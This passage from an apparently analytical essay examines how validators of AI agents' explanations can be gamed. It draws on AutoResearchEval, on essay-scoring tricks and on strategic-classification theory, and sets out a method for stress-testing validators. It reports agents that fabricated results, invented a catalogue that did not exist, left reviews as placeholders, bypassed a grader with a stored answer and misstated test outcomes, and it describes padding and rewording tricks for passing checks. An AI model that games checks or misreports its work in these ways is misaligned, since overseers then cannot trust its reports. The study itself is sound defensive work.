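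The agent chooses those commands, so it could choose easy ones. The system partly guards against this by measuring whether the commands exercise the source files the agent says they do. The agent may also report that it has given up and explain why, so it can be truthful when a program won't build.

### AutoResearchEval

Running a program again may confirm its result without confirming how the agent obtained it. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe a task in which an agent had to search for the best way to reduce errors in a quantum computer. The program it submitted contained a real search, but skipped it and returned a stored answer unless someone changed a setting. The grader never changed that setting, so the answer would look fine every time the grader ran the program.

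The case comes from AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 agent runs. Fei and colleagues built 100 research tasks from published papers in seven fields. They told the agent what earlier research had found and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's results. The agent then had to form a hypothesis, find sources, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review its own work. Eight combinations of model and software attempted each task once, averaging 92 steps per run.

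To find out what went wrong in each run, the researchers gave a model judge the report, the task, the complete log, and the code and data files the agent left behind. Where a task had an automatic scorer, the judge could also examine the scorer's code and the hidden answers. It could repeat calculations and had up to 90 turns. It wrote a long analysis, and in a second pass a model assigned each problem to one of 45 types of failure.

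Three experts labelled 50 of the runs by hand. The table compares their labels with the judge's and with those from a single model call on the transcript.

| | Single call on the transcript | Judge with files and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its reported failures that the experts confirmed | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Share of the experts' failures that it found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.53 | 0.75 |

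The judge was clearly better, and it came fairly close to agreeing with the experts as much as they agreed with one another, which was 0.85 after five rounds of refining the definitions. Fei and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that finding these failures requires access to the files, but the comparison can't establish that because the two methods differed in other ways. Although both used Claude Opus 5, only the judge had a detailed rubric, tools, many turns and a program that sent back inadequate analyses. Some logs exceeded four million characters, so being able to search them in stages may have helped a lot by itself. To isolate the value of the files, someone would have to run the same judge twice, once with the files and once with only the transcript.

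The validation has other limits. Fei and colleagues refined their definitions on the same 50 runs, and the experts used a language model to help decide which of the judge's findings matched their own. They report agreement only for all failure types combined, and say that the types that require judging the agent's reasoning are less reliable.

With those cautions, the judge found that in 72% of the 800 runs, the code did something different from what the agent said it would do. In 60%, the report contained claims that the judge couldn't trace to the code or logs. The file that contradicted the claim was often in the agent's own folder. The share of runs with fabricated results varied much more between models, from 3% for the two Claude models to 36% for Qwen3.7-max. More capable models may therefore invent fewer results and still describe work they didn't do.

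In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent reviewed its own work, identified a serious flaw and left its conclusion unchanged. In one run, a simple model for predicting a building's energy use beat a neural network by 22.4%. The agent wrote in its review that the network was almost certainly broken and the result "uninterpretable", but still opened its abstract with the 22.4% figure. A check that compared each statement with the record would pass both, because the arithmetic and the criticism are correct. The checker would have to compare the abstract with the review to notice the problem.

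### A checker for the judge's own writing

The judge's analysis is itself an explanation written by an agent, and Fei and colleagues didn't accept it on trust. A program checks each analysis and returns it if it breaks any of a long list of rules. These are the main ones:

| What the program checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole analysis | Normally at least 16,000 characters and 28 issues |
| Length of issues | No more than 28% of issues under 200 characters, and no more than 5% under 100 |
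| Evidence anchors | At least 85% of issues contain a specific detail, such as a number, file name or line reference |
| Repetition | No more than 8% near-duplicate text |
| Copying | No more than 20% of the text copied from the run's files |
| Quotations | A minimum number that the program can find in those files |

The judge's instructions require at least 200 characters for every issue, but the program accepts some shorter ones. Unlike many length floors, these limits have some empirical basis, because Fei and colleagues derived them from 134 earlier analyses and set them low enough that most analyses of that kind would pass. The limits are therefore realistic, but they are based on the length of the earlier analyses, not their accuracy.

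The combined rules are much harder to satisfy with filler than a minimum length alone. A judge that pads its analysis by repeating itself exceeds the limit on near-duplicates, and one that pastes in the agent's report exceeds the limit on copying. The anchor rule is weaker than it sounds, because the program only checks for something in the right form. "At line 4127, the agent failed to consider alternatives" would count as anchored even if line 4127 were blank. Only the last two rules compare the text with the run's files, and the program can apply them only when it has those files.

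The quota of issues could also encourage the judge to report problems where there are few. If an analysis fails, the judge receives a list of the broken rules and must report at least five more issues than before, even if the only fault was a slightly short section. The instructions tell the judge to look for real problems instead of splitting one into three, and they allow fewer issues for runs with little to analyse. On the 50 labelled runs, the experts hadn't marked about 15% of the failures the judge reported, though nobody knows how many of these came from the quota.

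The kappa of 0.75 is for the whole system, and Fei and colleagues give no separate result for any of these rules. They mention that many first attempts failed by narrowly missing a single length or count limit and that a fresh attempt fixed this, but they don't say whether the second version was more accurate. Removing one rule at a time and rescoring the judge on the 50 labelled runs would show which rules matter.

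### An empty review and an invented method

Two cases in AutoResearchEval suggest where simple text checks are useful and where they aren't. In the first, an agent running the model GLM-5.2 had to name the weakest point of its research. In the file it delivered, the answer was "To be filled in Stage F after re-reading report.md." A second question, about what would change the agent's mind, had a similar placeholder. The agent had done real experiments and reached a fairly honest conclusion, but it had never written the review.

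A phrase filter for "to be filled in" would have caught both placeholders with almost no effort. A minimum length might not have, since the first has 51 characters, one more than Edovo requires of its learners. Surface checks work well for finding explanations that nobody has written, because the agent isn't trying to hide anything and has no reason to reword the placeholder.

In the second case, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two older texts on heredity and environment. In its report, the agent described an extra check on the results, a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only lists of 10 and 11 features with scores that the agent itself had assigned. The agent also said it had coded both texts in full, although the downloads had been cut short. A model that graded the report without comparing it with the code gave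 it full marks on every criterion.

This report would have passed any length floor and a phrase filter. The 30 and the 14 would have counted in its favour under the anchor rule, because they are specific numbers. The judge with access to the files could look for the catalogue and find it missing.

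## What the cases share, and what they predict for explanation checks

The agent that described a catalogue it had never made got full marks from a model that graded only its report. Students had similar success with keyword lists and memorised essays. Both the agent and the students supplied the feature the grader checked for without doing the work that usually goes with it.

| Case | What the check measured | How the writer learned the rule | Cost of the fake | Gain | What limited it |
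|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays meant to trick e-rater, 2001 | Length, structure, cue words | ETS explained it | At the cheapest, copying paragraphs | 20 of 30 scores at least a point too high | Later flags for repetition; human readers |
| Rare synonyms in GRE essays | Word length and rarity | The simulation took this as given | A memorised list of up to 25 words | A point or more for 10 to 15% of weak essays | The small weight of these features |
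| BABEL | Vocabulary, structure, length | ETS's published description | Four weeks of programming, then seconds per essay | Mostly 5s and 6s for nonsense | A detector trained on BABEL; human readers |
| Edgenuity | Keywords | An instant grade and the displayed answers | A list of guesses | From 50 to 100 | No known change to the rule |
| Templates in Pearson's English test | Grammar, structure, vocabulary | Coaching schools and videos | About 225 memorised words | Unknown | A list of known templates; human raters |
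| Vanik's phrase hook | 49 banned phrases | The correction after each match | Rewording, or stopping a second time | Possibly an early end to the task | Nothing in the hook |
| "I reread CLAUDE2.md" | A tool call and a fixed sentence | The hook's own instruction | A short read and one sentence | Most of a file left unread | The user, after the agent broke a rule |
| The invented catalogue | Whatever the model grader looked for | Perhaps never | One paragraph | Full marks | A judge with access to the files |

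We can't infer from these cases how often gaming succeeds, because tricks that fail rarely make the news. But in every row, faking good work took far less effort than doing it, and keeping the scoring criteria secret gave little protection. The Independent reports one Edgenuity student's estimate that the keywords were online "nine times out of ten", so students often didn't need to guess them.

Using rare synonyms was the only trick that mostly failed without anyone having to catch it. In the other cases, whatever stopped the trick came from outside the original scoring rule, such as a second reader, a collection of known fakes or the agent's own files.

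### When faking is the cheaper route

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change their own features before the rule is applied. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children with more books at home tend to do better at school. Parents who know the rule can buy an attic full of books and leave them unread.

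The same reasoning applies to a writer facing a validator. The writer chooses the text $x$ that gives the best result after costs:

$$\max_x \; V\cdot\text{pass}(x) - c(x)$$

Here $V$ is what passing is worth to the writer, $\text{pass}(x)$ is 1 if the validator accepts the text and 0 otherwise, and $c(x)$ is the effort of producing the text, including any work behind it. A writer will fake a feature if faking it takes less effort than earning it and less than passing is worth. So a feature stays informative only where faking it takes more effort than earning it, or more than passing is worth.

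In this example, which uses invented numbers, passing is worth 10 units of effort to the agent that fixed the payment form. (In training, this would be the reward.) Finding out why the form charged customers twice takes 6 units, and writing takes 0.1 per 100 characters. The last row of the table adds a second requirement, a test that reproduces the double charge. Writing that test takes 1 unit for an agent that knows the cause, while forging a convincing one takes 9.

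| Rule | Net value of a true explanation | Net value of padding |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 characters | 10 − 6 − 0.2 = 3.8 | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 |
| At least 2,000 characters | 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| At least 8,000 characters | 10 − 6 − 8 = −4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| At least 200 characters and the test | 10 − 6 − 0.2 − 1 = 2.8 | 10 − 0.2 − 9 = 0.8 |

Raising the minimum length never closes the gap of 6 between the true explanation and the padded one, because both need the extra words. At a minimum of 8,000 characters, the padded explanation is still worth writing but the true one no longer is. The required test makes the true explanation the better option. An agent could still forge the test, but forging it only has to take more work than finding the cause.

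Hardt and colleagues treat every change a person makes as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, also allow for effort that the evaluator wants. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points each to the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone.

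If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points and an hour of study adds 2, so the student cheats. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies. To match an hour of study on both, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 48 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when dishonesty can match an hour of study in less than an hour, no scheme that rewards higher marks can get the student to study.

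Extra rules therefore help if each one needs a separate fake while a single honest effort satisfies them all. The payment validator fails this condition because one stock passage supplies both the 200 characters and the word "because". Checks against the record do better. A true account will agree with the test log, the changed files and the list of commands without further effort, but a false one may need a separate forgery for each. (Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is about scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to pass-or-fail rules and to people who only partly know the rule, which is closer to an agent's position.)

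Students have a reason for honest effort that agents mostly lack, because a student who learns to argue can use the skill in the next exam. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) starts from the result that, in a one-off decision, no rule can encourage improvement if improving takes more effort than gaming. When decisions repeat, a rule can sometimes encourage it anyway, because someone who improves keeps part of the benefit for the next round. If improving takes 3 units of effort and gaming takes 2, but half the effort of improving carries over to later rounds, improving effectively takes 1.5 units and becomes the better choice. An agent loses what it learns in a session unless somebody saves it or trains the model on it.

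A designer who can't make faking expensive can still make it less rewarding. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the feature that the designer sees as

$$x = \eta + m\,w\,\gamma$$

where $\eta$ is what the person would have done anyway, $\gamma$ is their ability to game, $w$ is the weight the designer gives the feature and $m$ is a constant. The larger the weight, the more the feature reflects $\gamma$ and the less useful it becomes. In their illustration, the best weight on data from people with no reason to game is 1. A designer who keeps refitting the rule as people respond ends up at 0.7, but would get more accurate decisions by committing to 0.6. This fits the fate of the rare synonyms, which gained little because e-rater gave word length and rarity so little weight. A validator that blocks gives its rule full weight, and a developer can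 reduce that weight by logging matches for someone to read.

Researchers can also measure how hard each feature is to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,557 people in Kenya installed an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them to change particular habits. Outgoing messages were easier to fake than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to fake than the variation in length. The researchers then built decision rules that took these differences into account. Telling people the rule reduced the accuracy of standard models by 23% on average, and that of the new ones by about 8%. A developer could similarly ask an agent to satisfy each of a validator's rules without doing the work, and record how many attempts and how much text it needs.

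### What happened when writing became cheap

If the model is right, a text feature should lose its value when it becomes much easier to produce. Something close to this happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs by sending a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models came into wide use, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 did. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job, but it stopped doing so after language models came into wide use.

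Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool the site launched in April 2023 that wrote a tailored proposal in one click. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the worker's reputation score rose by 22%. The tool may not have caused all of these changes, since GPT-4 had come out a month earlier. Cui and colleagues also found no overall change in hiring or in the share of jobs completed, so the weaker signal did no visible harm in the first five months.

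This is the best evidence outside education that text stops being a useful signal of quality once it takes little effort to produce. The proposals were neither false nor nonsensical, but they no longer distinguished good workers from bad ones. Employers responded by giving more weight to workers' past work. Tailored text has never taken agents much effort, and a checker can respond in a similar way by turning from an agent's explanation to its action record.

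### Six predictions

A developer could test several of the predictions below by switching a rule on for a random half of an agent's sessions.

A minimum length should add words to explanations but little content. BABEL's essays scored higher when they were longer, and a DeBERTa-based scorer gave an essay almost a point more when its text appeared twice. A test on agents could count the statements in each explanation that the action record confirms. The prediction is wrong if a minimum makes explanations 50% longer and the number of confirmed statements also rises by about 50%. It is most likely to be wrong for agents that first report only part of the information they have, such as one that adds the cause of the double charge after a rejection.

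Required phrases will probably become boilerplate, as "I reread CLAUDE2.md" did. Boilerplate fits any task, so one test is to show readers sentences containing "because" and ask which of five tasks each came from. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If readers do as well with sentences written when "because" was required as with sentences written when it wasn't, the agents are filling the required phrase with real content.

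Agents blocked for using banned phrases will probably reword them and otherwise carry on as before. The evidence for this is thin, because Vanik's analysis doesn't track what the agent did after a block. A hook might even improve the agent's behavior, because it tells the agent to keep working. Comparing a hook that blocks the phrases with one that only logs them would test the prediction. The prediction fails if blocking reduces unfinished work, as judged from the files, by about the same proportion as it reduces the banned phrases.

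A detector built for one trick should miss many examples of the next. Pearson had to keep adding templates to its list, and a medical grader trained on two tricks did no better against copied words than an untrained one. Similarly, *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) reports that even untrained readers could easily recognise machine-written essays five years earlier, which was no longer true once language models wrote them. But some defences carry over, since the medical grader learned to reject most mixed lists without seeing any in training. The prediction would be wrong if a detector caught tricks invented by an outsider about as often as those in its training data.

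The cases suggest that surface-feature checks will reject some explanations that are honest but short. The 2006 e-rater penalised short essays even when they had no errors, and a Nevada student blamed missing keywords for dozens of zeros. If a check sets a minimum length, some wrongful rejections are almost certain, so the rate matters most. To measure it, a developer can ask someone to pick out explanations that are true and sufficient, then count how many the validator rejects. If it rejects fewer than one in a hundred, including among the shortest, wrongful rejection isn't a serious problem for that agent.

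Finally, how well a validator agrees with human ratings on good-faith text should be a poor guide to how well it resists gaming. E-rater agreed with readers much less often on essays meant to trick it than on ordinary students' essays. Of two short-answer scorers, the one that agreed better with people accepted more gibberish. Cahill and colleagues also note Higgins and Heilman's finding that knowing an engine's design and settings isn't enough to estimate its susceptibility. To test the prediction, someone could rank a dozen validators by their agreement with people and by how many fakes they accept. If the validators with the best agreement consistently accept the fewest fakes, agreement is a better guide than the essay cases suggest. That could happen with model judges, since a more capable model may be better both at matching human ratings and at rejecting fakes.

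### Where agents differ from students

BABEL's nonsense was easy to catch once somebody built a detector, but agents' false accounts look like ordinary reports. In *AgentSWE*, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. A search for strange vocabulary would flag neither report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even when the work succeeds, the report can still misdescribe what the agent observed or what its files contain.

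A hook can also reject an agent's work several times, with a reason each time, whereas an exam candidate gets one attempt and no reasons for the score. This lets the agent get past a rule it has never seen in full.

Training a model on the check's results is likely to make gaming worse. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about how they would otherwise behave. A reward raises the stakes, so a phrase rule should lose its usefulness faster when it is used to train the model than when it is only used to check explanations within one session.

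On the other hand, many agents may have no wish to cheat. Theory helps little here because it usually assumes a motive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), for instance, assumes that people who can't see a rule will still try to get a better result from it. If an agent gains nothing by passing, the cost model predicts no gaming, and surface features stay as closely linked to quality as they are in good-faith text.

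Some recent tests support this more hopeful view. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and software small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. Most combinations did not once in 12 runs take the shortcut and report the job as done. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could read their tool calls.

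I would not conclude from this that agents' reports are generally reliable.

In the same assays, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with a user's false claim in all six replies that tested this, without mentioning that the project's documentation contradicted it. The scoring also relied partly on fixed lists of strings, so it could have missed false statements that used other wording. In AutoResearchEval's much longer runs, most reports contained claims that the judge couldn't trace to the record. Nothing suggests that a length or phrase rule prompted those claims. Long tasks leave more to misreport, and an agent can give a false account without trying to pass a check.

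The biggest difference from essay scoring is that the checker has a log of the agent's tool calls to compare with the explanation, which makes checking easier. Some of these comparisons take as little compute as a phrase filter. *Low-Cost Assays* counts runs in which the agent claimed that the tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command and never mentioned it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. A program can also check the order of events in the log, as *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* does, for example to see whether the last test run came after the last edit. But the log doesn't show why an agent preferred one design to another, so a stated reason is often as hard to check as a claim in an essay.

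### The case for surface checks

Surface checks are still an easy way to catch text that nobody has tried to disguise, such as the "To be filled in" that one agent left in place of a review. A low minimum length is the better filter for such text, as long as nobody takes a pass as a sign of quality. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 explanations are blank, a single word or a placeholder. A minimum of 20 characters and a search for common placeholders might catch 25 of them and wrongly reject 2 good explanations. A minimum of 200 characters might catch 28 and wrongly reject 150. These numbers are invented too, but a developer can get real ones from old logs in an afternoon.

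Another option is to check something other than the prose. The validator that Xu and colleagues built for their model judge accepts an output only if it has the right format, its references to the log are valid and the judge has read all the required evidence. The judge is also prompted to write notes and an analysis, but the validator doesn't enforce this. Padding the notes therefore doesn't help an output pass, though an output with empty notes could pass too.

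### Testing a validator before relying on it

ETS's method of altering answers and scoring them again works for validators with few changes. With a pass-or-fail check, the average gain in score is just the rise in the pass rate. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect at least 100 explanations that agents wrote before the validator existed, with their action records. Have a person mark each one as adequate or inadequate.
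2. Run the validator on all of them. Count the adequate explanations it rejects, and count the shortest quarter separately.
3. Alter the inadequate explanations without adding information. Copy the text, add a stock passage, restate the task or replace banned phrases with synonyms. Count how many more now pass.
4. Make the adequate explanations false, for instance by changing a test result. The validator should now reject them.
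5. Reword the adequate explanations without changing their meaning. The verdicts should stay the same.
6. Return rejected explanations to the agent with the error message but without its tools, and allow five revisions.
7. Ask someone who didn't build the validator to invent new tricks.

The sixth step separates the effect of rewriting an explanation from the effect of doing more work. An agent without tools can't fix a fault or run a test, so any new pass comes from what it writes. Someone should still read a sample of the successful revisions, because the agent may have added true details that it left out the first time.

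The payment validator, which requires at least 200 characters and the word "because", quickly fails this kind of test. The true explanation in the table is the 204-character one that reports the failing refund test.

| Text | Right verdict | Validator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Done because done." | Reject | Reject |
| The same sentence eleven times (208 characters) | Reject | Accept |
| The true explanation | Accept | Accept |
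| The true explanation with "since" in place of "because" | Accept | Reject |
| The true explanation, changed to report that all 31 tests pass | Reject | Accept |

Anyone could predict these results by reading the three rules, but a model judge's results can't be predicted that way, so the test is more valuable for a model judge. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a program that verifies agents' work. Before the researchers used the program, it had to reject forged success messages, wrong database queries and unchanged placeholder code. It also had to accept the reference solutions, since a verifier that rejects everything would pass the other tests.

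The number of altered explanations also matters. If none of 30 gets through, the true pass rate could still be about 10%, and even if none of 300 does, it could be 1%. An agent that can retry will find weaknesses of that size. The developer should also repeat the test whenever the agent, the judge or the error message changes, and after any training that used the validator's verdicts.

A limit on repeated text would stop the eleven copies, and dropping the "because" rule would stop the validator from rejecting explanations that use "since". The validator has to read the test log to catch the false test result.
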